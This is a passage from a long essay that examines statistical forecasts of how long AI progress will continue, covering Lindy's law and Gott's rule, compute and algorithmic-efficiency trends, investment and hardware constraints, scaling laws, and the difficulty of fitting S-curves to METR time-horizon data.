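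Scott Alexander applied the rule to AI in May 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He offers it as a default for people who don't understand what is driving a trend. For example, a visitor who reads that a geyser last erupted 100,000 years ago shouldn't expect an eruption in the next hour, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, one is quite likely. Alexander dates the present era of AI from 2019, so t = 7. With s = 2, the rule gives a 2/9, or 22%, chance that the trend ends within two years.

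He also writes that the trend should continue "on average" for another seven years. That is true of the median, but the mean is infinite. Under the rule, the total lifespan has a 1/2 chance of being between 7 and 14 years, a 1/4 chance of being between 14 and 28, a 1/8 chance of being between 28 and 56, and so on. Each band is half as likely as the one before, but the lifespans in it are twice as long, so every band adds the same amount to the mean, about five years, and there are infinitely many bands.

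If seven years is the *mean* remaining life rather than the median, the distribution must have fewer very long lifespans. The simplest such distribution squares the chance of survival, so the chance of ending within two years becomes 1 − (7/9)², or about 40%, and the median remaining life is less than three years. Both versions fit the slogan that a thing will last about as long again as it already has. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what it would mean for AI progress to follow a distribution of this kind.

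### A range that is hard to miss

Gott usually gives a 95% range of 1/39 to 39 times the present age. For a seven-year-old trend, that is about 0.2 to 273 more years. The rule would have been right if AI progress had stopped in August 2026, three months after Alexander's essay, and would also be right if it stopped in 2290.

Because the range is so wide, the rule passes most tests. Gott (2007) reports several tests in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*. On the day his *Nature* paper came out, 44 plays and musicals were running on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within their predicted ranges. Of the 312 world leaders in power that day whose cases he could settle, 295 (94.55%) left office within their predicted ranges.

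These successes show that the range is about as reliable as Gott claims for a large batch of things picked by date, but they don't show that it is useful. In 1996 Gott gave a 95% chance that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won baseball's World Series in 1917, would win it between 1999 and 5077. They won in 2005, and he counts this as a success. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, calculates that Gott's rule gave them only a 10% chance of winning by then. Assuming that all the major-league teams were equally likely to win each year would have given 26%.

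### When did the trend begin?

The rule's only input is the trend's age, and nobody agrees on it. Alexander calls the usual starting date of 2019 somewhat arbitrary. In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, he lists landmarks on the way to today's models, from the neural networks of the 1950s to the reasoning models of 2024. Another popular choice is 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Each date gives a different forecast:

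| Counting from | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| First neural networks (1950s) | about 70 years | 3% |
| Image-recognition contest (2012) | 14 years | 12% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 years | 18% |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 7 years | 22% |
| Chatbots (2022) | 4 years | 33% |
| Reasoning models (late 2024) | 2 years | 50% |

All of these dates are defensible, but the 3% figure applies to a research tradition and the 50% figure to a single technique. The age of neural networks is no reason to expect that reinforcement learning for reasoning will keep producing gains.

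The same problem affects forecasts of the next big invention. Alexander's second essay is a reply to the argument that human-level AI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The rule gives a 25% chance of another new paradigm within three years if the last one was the transformer, and a 60% chance if it was reasoning models.

### Do many models in a few years add evidence?

Optimists might answer that seven years is a poor description of the record, since those years contain dozens of models. A rule from the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace helps to check this. Suppose that every trial succeeds with the same unknown probability p, and that before the first trial all values of p between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. After n successes in a row, the plausibility of each value is proportional to pⁿ, so high values have gained on low ones. Averaging over all of them gives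 the chance that the next k trials all succeed:

(n + 1) / (n + k + 1)

Under Laplace's rule of succession, if each year of progress counts as one success, a technique that has progressed for seven years has an 8/10, or 80%, chance of progressing for two more.

Suppose the same seven years produced 28 model generations, four a year, and each improved on the last. The chance that the next generation is also an improvement is 29/30, or 97%. But two more years would produce eight generations, and the chance that all eight are improvements is 29/37, or about 78%. Counting 28 successes instead of 7 therefore slightly lowers the two-year forecast.

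| Unit of counting | Successes in 7 years | Chance that the next one succeeds | Chance of 2 more years | Chance of 10 more years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 7 | 89% | 80% | 44% |
| Generations, four a year | 28 | 97% | 78% | 42% |
| Weeks | 364 | 99.7% | 78% | 41% |

As the units get smaller, the two-year figure approaches 7/9, the value Lindy's law gives. More generations per year are a good reason to expect the next model to be better, but they don't justify more confidence about the next decade, because the decade will also contain more generations, each of which could fail.

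One exception is that a trend would last longer in years if developers slowed down, but only because less would happen each year. If they went from four generations a year to one, two years would include only two trials, and the chance of success in both would rise to 94%. Having many models also makes it easier to measure how steeply the trend has risen so far, but not to predict how long it will continue.

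In *The sigmoids won't save you*, a Hacker News discussion of Alexander's essay, one commenter joked that under Lindy's law, the longer a time bomb ticks, the less likely it is to go off soon, assuming that nobody can see the timer. Laplace's rule has the same weakness, because it also predicts that a trend will last longer the longer it has already lasted, even if the trend is about to end.

### Dogs and atoms

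Caves had made nearly the same point about Gott in 2000. In one of his examples, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes and can see that it has been running for 20. The prisoner has exactly ten minutes left, but Gott's rule gives a two-thirds chance of living at least that long. The rule also gives a woman celebrating her 50th birthday an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150.

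Caves accepts that something observed at a random moment is equally likely to be anywhere in its life. But he argues that this is only useful to somebody who doesn't know its age. A person who does know the age should start with how long things of that kind tend to last, rule out every lifespan shorter than the present age, and scale up the probabilities of the rest. If Π(x) is the chance, judged in advance, that a trend lasts at least x years, then the chance that it lasts s more years is

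Π(t + s) / Π(t)

This agrees with Gott's rule only if Π(x) is proportional to 1/x, which means that half the trends that reach any given age must last to twice that age. That could be true of technology trends, but it is an empirical claim and doesn't follow from the observer not being special.

In 1999 Caves tried to settle the matter with a bet. He collected the ages of 24 dogs that belonged to people in his department, and picked the six that were over ten years old. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each one, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favour, that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, so Gott should have expected to make $3,000. Gott declined. In 2008 Caves contacted the owners and found that all six dogs had died, and that he would have won every bet.

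Gott replies that nobody should apply the rule to just the oldest or youngest dogs, because these are special by definition. He expected the 95% range to be right for at least 22 of all 24 dogs. He is probably right, but that doesn't justify the forecast for AI. In a large group of dogs, the rule predicts too long a life for the old ones and too short a life for the puppies, and a wide enough range hides both errors. The AI forecast is about one trend, whose age everyone using the rule claims to know. Whether seven years is young or old for such a trend depends on how long these trends usually last, which the rule leaves out.

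Dogs become more likely to die as they age. Age makes no difference to an excited atom, since, as Caves points out, one that has not yet decayed has the same prospects as one that was excited a moment ago. Under Lindy's law, survival makes further survival more likely. AI progress could plausibly follow any of these patterns. If it is using up something finite, such as written text or investors' money, it becomes more likely to stop as it ages. If the main danger is a sudden shock from outside, such as an invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the advanced chips, its age makes little difference. If each year of progress shows that the technique is sturdier than people thought, Lindy's law is about right.

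Several commenters on Hacker News made versions of this objection. One wanted evidence that the lifespans of exponential growth curves follow the distribution that Lindy's law requires. Another noted that deciding which kind of process AI is is much the same as deciding whether its growth has a limit, which was the original question. In defense of Lindy's law, a commenter pointed out that computers use the same rule of thumb to allocate processor time, since new programs tend to finish quickly and old ones tend to keep running. Engineers have good reason to trust the rule here, because they can check it against the records of millions of programs. There are far fewer technology trends to check it against, and it isn't obvious which of them resemble the trend in AI.

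### Nobody picked this trend at random

Gott wouldn't use his formula at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin and so haven't arrived at a random moment. People ask about the future of language models because the progress has been striking, so they aren't asking at a random moment either.

It is hard to tell which way this biases the answer. One Hacker News commenter argued that more people hear about a fad as it spreads, so a person who has just heard of it is probably seeing it near its peak. In the extreme case where people only ask about a trend in the second half of its life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years doubles from 22% to 44%. But people might instead ask early, as wedding guests do when they wonder how long the marriage will last. If people only ask in the first half, a seven-year-old trend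 must have at least seven years left, so the chance is zero. The 22% is right only if these two effects are absent or cancel out, which nobody has shown.

### What would count as the end?

The end of a trend is less obvious than the fall of the Berlin Wall or the death of a dog. If METR's time horizon had been doubling every four months and slowed to doubling every twelve, some people would say that the trend had ended, while others would point out that growth was still exponential.

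Alexander writes that the rule gives the median time until a trend "changes shape". An acceleration counts as a change of shape too, so the 22% is the chance of any marked change, not just of a stall, and some of those changes would alarm Alexander more than the trend itself. The definition also requires people to count a trend's age from its last change of shape. Reasoning models have pulled well ahead of the older kind on Epoch's index, so there is a fair case that the last change came with the first reasoning models in late 2024, and that Alexander should have put the chance at roughly 50%.

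Even a correct forecast of how long the trend will last would leave open whether it reaches any given goal.

### Who has to give reasons?

Alexander mainly uses the rule to shift the burden of proof. He was writing against people who answer every rising curve by saying that all exponentials eventually flatten out, and his essay collects forecasts that trends would level off sooner than they did. He argues that someone who expects AI to stop short of a worrying level should either model what is driving the progress or explain why they aren't starting from Lindy's law.

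He is right that "it must stop some time" is no reason to expect a stop next year. The rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 12.5% chance of ending within a year, but a 59% chance of ending within ten, so anyone confident of another decade also needs reasons beyond the trend's age. One commenter thought the proper default was "I don't know what's going to happen". In practice this differs little from a 95% range of 0.2 to 273 years for the trend's remaining life, and readers are less likely to mistake it for a measurement.

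Alexander and Caves both prefer to forecast from an understanding of the process. Caves thinks Gott's rule is the best option only when nobody can identify a relevant time scale, which is rare for human creations. Alexander gives the example of an epidemic, which people can forecast if they know how fast the disease spreads and how many people it could still infect.

One of Gott's own examples shows how much such knowledge helps. When his *Nature* paper appeared, Bill Clinton had been president for 127 days. From that number alone, Gott's 95% range for Clinton's remaining time in office was 3 to 4,953 days. The record of earlier presidents narrowed it to between 72 and 4,295. Adding the constitutional limit of two terms and the historical rates of re-election, death and resignation gave 226 to 2,796, and Clinton left after another 2,795 days. The language-model boom has no comparable record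 of earlier booms and no fixed limit on its length. But people do know what data centres cost and how quickly companies are building them. They know less about how long researchers will keep finding ways around a shortage of training data, and very little about why larger models keep getting better. Even this incomplete knowledge is a better basis for a forecast than the trend's age alone.

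## What keeps the progress going, and could it stop?

Language models got better each year because developers bought more computing power, prepared better data, found better training methods, hired more researchers and let finished models work longer on each answer. All of this costs money. A chart of progress against the date shows only the combined effect of these inputs, so it is a good guide to the future only while they keep growing at about their past rates.

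### More computing every year

Outsiders know most about training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, which covers the period up to November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown 5x a year since 2020 (90% range 4x to 6x), or about 10,000-fold in all. The estimate is least certain for the newest models because, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch has little data on closed models since early 2025.

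Most of the growth in training compute comes from spending. Training costs rise about 3.5x a year, and a dollar spent on chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance each year, which together imply that compute grows about 5.2x a year. This matches the measured growth partly by luck, since the chip figure only goes back to 2023. If spending on training stopped rising, better chips would increase compute by only about half each year.

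Developers have also lengthened their biggest training runs, by about 1.4x a year according to Epoch AI. It expects runs to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027 (90% range 2025 to 2029), because a developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute of 5x a year would fall to 5/1.4, or about 3.6x, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

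### Getting more from the same computing

Better algorithms and data let a developer reach the same ability with less compute. If a new method needs only a third as much, researchers call this a 3x efficiency gain, and they combine it with the growth in computing:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

Nobody knows how fast efficiency improves. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates with error bars that run from 1.1x to 300x a year. In it, Anson Ho guesses 10x, with an 80% range of 2x to 50x, though he holds the guess loosely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gets 6x, 10x and 20x from three methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a higher estimate, while *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds about 3x for a related quantity, the efficiency of running open models.

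One common way to measure progress is to pick a level of ability, find models that reached it with less and less compute, and calculate how fast the requirement fell. So few models are suitable that a single pair can produce an absurd estimate. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute requirement would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

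Compute and algorithms also improved at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. Ho suspects that better data explains much of the gain, and that much of the rest comes from a few ideas that help more at larger scales. In one set of experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, in very small training runs, and 26 times as efficient in runs 30 times larger. Extending that pattern to modern scales gives a gain of more than 20,000x, although the largest experiments were about five orders of magnitude smaller than modern training runs. If the pattern holds, part of what researchers call algorithmic progress depends on compute growth and would stop if compute stopped growing.

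### If compute growth fell from 5x to 2x

Suppose capability follows the logarithm of effective compute, so that every tenfold increase adds the same number of points. If compute grows 5x a year and algorithms become 3x more efficient, effective compute grows 15x a year, which is 1.18 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 15). If compute growth slows to 2x a year and algorithms keep improving at the same rate, effective compute grows 6x a year, or 0.78 tenfold increases (log₁₀ 6), and yearly capability gains fall by about a third.

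Suppose the faster growth produces the 14 points a year that the Epoch Capabilities Index has gained since reasoning models arrived.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Effective compute with 5x compute | Effective compute with 2x compute | Index points a year after the slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 10x | 4x | 8.4 |
| 3x | 15x | 6x | 9.3 |
| 10x | 50x | 20x | 10.7 |
| 3x, falling to 1.6x as compute slows | 15x | 3.2x | 6.0 |

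In the last row, algorithmic gains depend entirely on scale and slow down in proportion to compute. If 5 points still correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon, the doubling time would lengthen from about 4.3 months to 6.5 months in the second row and 10 months in the last.

So even a severe slowdown in computing wouldn't produce a plateau on these assumptions. If compute stopped growing altogether, progress would depend on whether algorithmic gains need scale. Gains that don't need it would still add 5.7 points a year at 3x, but gains that depend entirely on it would add nothing. The example also attributes all of the recent progress to training, though some of it came from letting models think for longer.

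### Money, memory and power

Investment was still growing in late 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on data centres and other long-lived assets in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers had delivered capacity late, but its finance chief said that demand still exceeded supply (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after its investments, fell from $14.8 billion to −$42.4 billion in a year. A company can't sustain negative free cash flow indefinitely without borrowing or earning more.

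The leading AI companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year through 2025, while the world's total grew 3x a year. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total and kept growing 4x a year while the total grew 3x, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. After that, they could grow only slightly faster than the industry. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter was growing 6x a year in 2023 but now grows about 2.5x a year, not far above the 2x in the example.

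Epoch calculates that sustaining 4x annual growth from that point would mean more than doubling capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. It thinks this could happen only if AI greatly sped up economic growth. It doesn't predict a sudden stop, because even flat spending adds chips every year and the chips keep improving. In November 2026, the leading companies showed little sign of this spending constraint. Epoch AI's *Publications* puts growth in compute spending at 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI.

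Memory chips are a tighter constraint. *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, in Hindustan Times, reports that the finance chief of SK Hynix, one of the three big makers, expects shortages through 2030. It also cites a forecast that production capacity for DRAM, the main type of memory, will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028, which is only about 22% a year. AI companies can outbid phone and laptop makers for a while, but this growth, too, comes from taking a larger share of the supply.

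Electricity is harder to judge, because companies ask for more of it than they will use. British applications for grid connections rose from 41 to 125 gigawatts in less than a year, but TechRadar's *The AI infrastructure paradox* warns that a place in the queue doesn't mean a developer has financing or customers. Completed sites are better evidence, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* finds that the power capacity of the largest site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so a slowdown in construction should be visible well before it affects the models.

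### What a scaling law can and can't predict

The worked example took the link between compute and capability for granted. The best evidence for a regular link comes from scaling laws, curves that researchers fit to the errors of many models of different sizes. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error at predicting text falls as a power of the training compute C:

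error ∝ C^(−α)

If α is 0.05, for example, every tenfold increase in compute lowers the error by about 11%. This relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales on both axes. *The Scaling Hypothesis* points out that GPT-3 stayed on the line several orders of magnitude beyond the range of the original measurements.

Kaplan's team also recommended that developers use most of any larger computing budget for a bigger model rather than more training text. That advice lasted until 2022, when a team at DeepMind concluded that model size and the amount of text should grow in about equal proportion. To test this, the team trained a model called Chinchilla, which beat a DeepMind model four times its size that had used the same amount of compute. The team noted that most of the models in Kaplan's tests had been very small.

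Small differences in slope matter a lot over a long extrapolation. Suppose one rule makes the ideal model five times larger for every tenfold increase in compute, and another makes it three times larger. The model sizes they give differ by a factor of 1.7 after one tenfold increase and by a factor of nearly eight after four.

In this case the short range made people too pessimistic. Kaplan's line described models trained in one way, and a better training method got more out of the same amount of computation. But such a law can also be too optimistic. The simple formula has the error shrinking towards zero, which is impossible because even a perfect predictor can't know exactly what a writer will say next. The curve must flatten somewhere, and the early points give little indication of where.

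### When one S-curve follows another

A trend can outlast the techniques that produce it. In his essay on sigmoids for Astral Codex Ten, Alexander uses the airspeed record as an example. Propeller aircraft reached their limit, then turbojets took over and reached theirs, and ramjets raised the record to about 3,500 km/h. The record stayed there because no country wanted to pay for the next kind of engine.

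Suppose one technique levels off at 10 units of performance, the next at 100 and the one after that at 1,000, and each replaces the last after five years. A chart of the best performance over time would show roughly steady exponential growth, tenfold every five years, even though every technique on it leveled off. The growth continues only if researchers have another technique ready in time, and smooth growth so far doesn't guarantee that they will.

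Richard Foster argued in 1986 that every technology matures by nature. Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, tested several kinds of curve on 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 technology-years of data. A model in which performance jumps, stays level and jumps again predicted better than the standard S-curves. Moore's law, the steady doubling associated with computer chips, didn't hold for all the technologies even within a single market.

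Progress can resume after a long plateau. Sood and Tellis describe how gas-discharge lighting stagnated for years and fell behind arc-discharge lighting, then regained the lead after almost 20 years through a large improvement. Their examples are mostly physical products, so the length of these plateaus is no guide to AI, but they show that a few years without progress don't prove a technology has reached its limit.

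### Are reasoning models the same technique?

In late 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a prominent believer in scale, told Reuters that the 2010s had been the age of scaling and "now we're back in the age of wonder and discovery once again". *Is AI progress slowing down?* quotes the remark but says that declaring model scaling dead is premature. Sceptics say pretraining levelled off, as they had predicted, and a new technique then rescued the industry, while optimists say the old technique continued with an extra stage of training.

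Epoch AI's *AI software progress* rates the move to reasoning models as an improvement as big as the transformer on some benchmarks, so sceptics who count the transformer as a new technique have some reason to count reasoning as one too. On the other hand, a reasoning model is built from a pretrained model, whereas a jet engine isn't built from a propeller engine. Reinforcement learning is more like an afterburner, which adds thrust to an existing jet engine and uses much more fuel.

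Even if reasoning counts as new, "levelled off" is too strong, because models without it kept improving on Epoch's index, only more slowly. Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, says that growth in pretraining compute has stalled. This means that developers stopped adding compute at the old rate, which they can do without having reached a ceiling. GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI chose to put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. OpenAI may have found pretraining poor value for money, but that could change if prices do.

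Whether language models reach a dead end depends on where one technique ends and the next begins. They never will if every addition counts as part of the same technique and somebody keeps adding things, but if every addition counts as a new technique, each one is soon finished and the sceptics are always right. Both sides could make their claims testable by defining the technique before the results come in. Optimists could say now, for instance, whether a system that keeps learning after its release would still count as a language model. Both sides could also avoid the problem of definition by predicting what improvement the next tenfold increase in a particular input will bring.

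### The price of longer thinking

Ord doubts that scaling up reinforcement learning will improve models very much. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he compares it with scaling up inference compute, the computing a finished model uses to answer. On a chart that OpenAI published with o1, 100 times more inference compute raised the score on a mathematics competition from roughly 20% to 80%, while 100 times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. That is about half the slope on a logarithmic scale, so matching the larger gain would take two 100-fold increases, or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

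Developers got impressive results because they started with very little reinforcement learning and could multiply it cheaply. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, so most further gains would have to come from letting models think longer. A company pays for training once and spreads the cost over all its customers, but it pays for thinking on every task.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls by very roughly 5–10x a year. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the overall cost. Epoch also doubts the 10,000x figure because OpenAI left the numbers off the horizontal axis and because better training methods can make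 the slope steeper.

The second objection is stronger. Falling prices help customers who can wait a year, but Ord's argument is about the cost of going beyond the best current model. Making existing abilities cheaper doesn't create new ones, although it does free computing power for trying to develop them.

Evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI found in November that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year. This was faster than the 2.6x growth in raw computing because the hardware had become better suited to running agents. But in May, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. The year's rapid gains in capability don't refute Ord, who expected appreciable slowing only from 2027.

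### Can AI take over the research?

The most ambitious argument for continued progress is that AI systems will do the research work themselves. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, by October 2026 OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. Usage is an input, and people can use a tool heavily even if it helps only a little. Output has grown more slowly. Contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding product, added very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier.

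Whether such help could make progress self-reinforcing depends on the returns to research. These can be measured by a number r, defined so that doubling all the research effort to date multiplies the efficiency of training by 2^r. If r is above 1, better AI produces enough further research for progress to keep accelerating, while below 1 the acceleration dies out. Published estimates of r include values above and below 1. Ho thinks runaway progress is less likely than he used to, because researchers can't confirm many ideas without large training runs, and adding AI researchers doesn't provide the chips for those runs. In November, Epoch tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees.

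A slowdown in today's models wouldn't rule out progress by other routes. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) tries to estimate how hard those routes are. He thinks extrapolating from present abilities is a poor way to forecast progress on tasks AI can't yet do at all. For example, a 2016 table of what AI could do, by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, didn't include programming, mathematics or image generation. Erdil starts instead from the human brain, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A person of 30 has lived for about 10⁹ seconds, so learning to think like an adult takes at most about 10²⁴ operations. Developers already use more than that, but they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

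Evolution found the right algorithm with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, a limit Erdil derives from thermodynamics. He estimates that people have used up to 10³⁰ operations so far and expects that total to grow 1,000-fold by 2030. If the algorithm is equally likely to turn up at each of the fifteen tenfold steps between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵, the three steps expected by 2030 give a 20% chance of finding it, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He considers this conservative, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute. But the estimate depends heavily on the upper limit, which is the most evolution could have used and may be far more than it needed. With a limit of 10³⁶, the same arithmetic would give 50% before the halving.

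## Can a few years of data show where progress will level off?

Growth along an S-curve slows before it stops, so careful analysis might reveal the slowdown early enough to estimate the ceiling. In February 2026, three researchers tried this with METR's time horizons and concluded that the fastest growth was already over. Newer models soon had time horizons far above their curve. Most of what went wrong is mathematical and would affect anyone who tried the same thing with so short a record.

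### How far an S-curve falls below an exponential

A logistic curve for the time horizon h has the formula

h = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, k is the initial growth rate and t₀ is the date of the inflection point. Long before t₀, the exponential term in the denominator is so large that the 1 hardly matters, and the curve is almost the same as the exponential

E = L e^(k(t − t₀))

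Dividing one by the other gives h/E = 1 / (1 + e^(k(t − t₀))), and subtracting that from 1 gives

1 − h/E = h/L

So the logistic curve lies below its matching exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% below, and at half the ceiling it is 50% below. For a trend that starts out doubling every four months, the figures are:

| Months before or after the inflection point | Share of the ceiling reached, and shortfall from the exponential | Doubling time at that moment |
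|---|---|---|
| 17 before | 5% | 4.2 months |
| 12 before | 11% | 4.5 months |
| 8 before | 20% | 5 months |
| 4 before | 33% | 6 months |
| 0 | 50% | 8 months |
| 4 after | 67% | 12 months |
| 8 after | 80% | 20 months |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The lower end is 47% below the estimate. The shortfall is smaller than that for nearly all of the 17 months before the inflection point, so the uncertainty in a single model's measurement is enough to hide the slowdown.

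Measuring more models helps only somewhat, because they all attempt the same tasks. An oddity in the few long tasks therefore affects all the recent results at once. Forecasters also have to estimate the matching exponential from the same points, and a slightly slower exponential will account for much of the shortfall.

The choice of tasks can change the estimated doubling time as much as a real slowdown would. When METR changed its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*. The old estimate is about a quarter longer than the new one, and a logistic curve's doubling time lengthens by the same proportion as the curve rises from near zero to a fifth of its ceiling.

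### Ten per cent either way

None of this would matter with perfect data, because three exact values determine a logistic curve, including its ceiling. For example, an S-curve with a ceiling of 100, on which the ratio of progress made to progress remaining doubles every period, can have values of 1.0, 3.9 and 13.9 at periods 0, 2 and 4. Solving for the ceiling from the unrounded values gives 100.

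If the last measurement is 10% too low, at 12.5, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 42. If it is 10% too high, at 15.3, the calculation gives no ceiling, because growth is then slightly faster over the second pair of periods than over the first.

Cook, in *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, ran a more realistic test. He took a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1, picked 16 random points on it, added small random errors, and used standard software to estimate the ceiling. When all the points came from before the inflection point, the software failed to find an answer. When the points extended to 88% of the ceiling, estimates from repeated trials ranged from 0.83 to 1.70. A trend that starts out doubling every four months reaches 88% of its ceiling almost a year after the inflection point. Cook's errors were the same size everywhere, which obscures the early part of the curve, where the values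 are tiny. But a reader who tried a different method with 10,000 early points reported that the growth rate became clear while the ceiling remained uncertain.

The physicist Theodore Modis is a strong proponent of S-curve forecasting and estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 S-curves. He and Alain Debecker ran a large simulation to test how far such fits can be trusted. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives the resulting rule of thumb. If the data cover at least half of the curve's range and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true value with 90% confidence.

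That is a respectable result, but time horizons don't meet the second condition, and nobody can tell whether they meet the first. A forecaster can't know that the data cover half of the range without knowing the ceiling, which the fit was supposed to find.

Fitted S-curves are also more likely to put the ceiling too low than too high. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, warns that all fitting programs tend to make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and that noisier data make this worse. He recommends fitting the curve several times with different weights on the points and keeping the highest ceiling, within reason. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later. This was an error in the usual direction, though he rightly points out that it was within the expected error.

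Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, found a related bias in the timing. They simulated an epidemic and repeatedly fitted a logistic curve as cases accumulated. Until the real inflection point arrived, the estimated one kept moving later and was almost always close to the date of the forecast. They report similar failures with real data. A paper from July 2020 predicted that COVID-19 would peak that October and infect about 14 million people worldwide, but by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote, the count was at least ten times that. They chose these cases because the forecasts failed, so the cases don't show how often such forecasts fail, but the simulation gives a good reason to expect this kind of failure.

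### A ceiling that leaves no trace

So far the only problem has been noise, and enough good data would eventually overcome it. There is a worse problem, because logistic curves are only one kind of S-curve. Sandberg and colleagues write the general case as

growth per unit of time = k × H(h) × h

where H is a damping factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve, H = 1 − h/L, so the damping begins at once and increases steadily. This is why the early data contain at least a faint trace of the ceiling.

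But H could also stay at exactly 1 until h reaches half the ceiling, then begin to fall. Growth would be perfectly exponential up to that point. Curves with ceilings of 1, 2 and 5 would be identical up to 0.5, and even infinitely many exact measurements below 0.5 couldn't distinguish them.

The logistic form comes from assumptions that suit a simple epidemic, in which people meet at random and each infection leaves one fewer person to infect. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* gives a case where these assumptions fail. The first people to buy a new gadget are enthusiasts. If ordinary customers behave differently, forecasters cannot tell from sales to enthusiasts how many the public will eventually buy.

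AI progress could easily be of this second kind. Limited production of memory chips doesn't slow training until developers need more chips than factories can make. If models can't learn a skill from checkable answers, that may not limit their scores until the tests include that skill. Analyzing the trend so far can't reveal a limit that hasn't yet affected it.

### The curve with its turning point in June 2025

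Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania reanalysed METR's data in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) and estimated that progress had already passed an inflection point. METR had mentioned S-curves in its original paper, but said that its fit put the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues took the 15 models that METR labelled state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve with adjustable height, steepness and timing. The fit put the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before they published.

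The fit was measured by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between each curve and METR's values for the models. The error was 27 for the S-curve and 340 for METR's exponential. These figures are presumably in squared minutes, so the typical miss was about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

They also offered an explanation. In a second model, they treated a system's horizon as its base ability, which comes mostly from pretraining, multiplied by a boost from reasoning:

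horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base ability and reasoning each follow their own S-curve over time, with weights γ₁ and γ₂, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection point for base ability is November 21, 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the one for reasoning is June 6, 2026. On this account, improvement in base ability was slowing because scaling had become too expensive, and reasoning arrived in time to keep the overall trend going.

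Ge and colleagues prove that, roughly, a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly each time one of the curves passes its inflection point, and levels off after the last one does. So progress stops without further breakthroughs. They read METR's forecast as a bet that new breakthroughs will keep arriving, as they have over the past decade.

They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. They were less careful in the conclusion, where they argued that the increase "is not exponential", and they gave the later conference version the firmer title *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

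### Why a better fit proved so little

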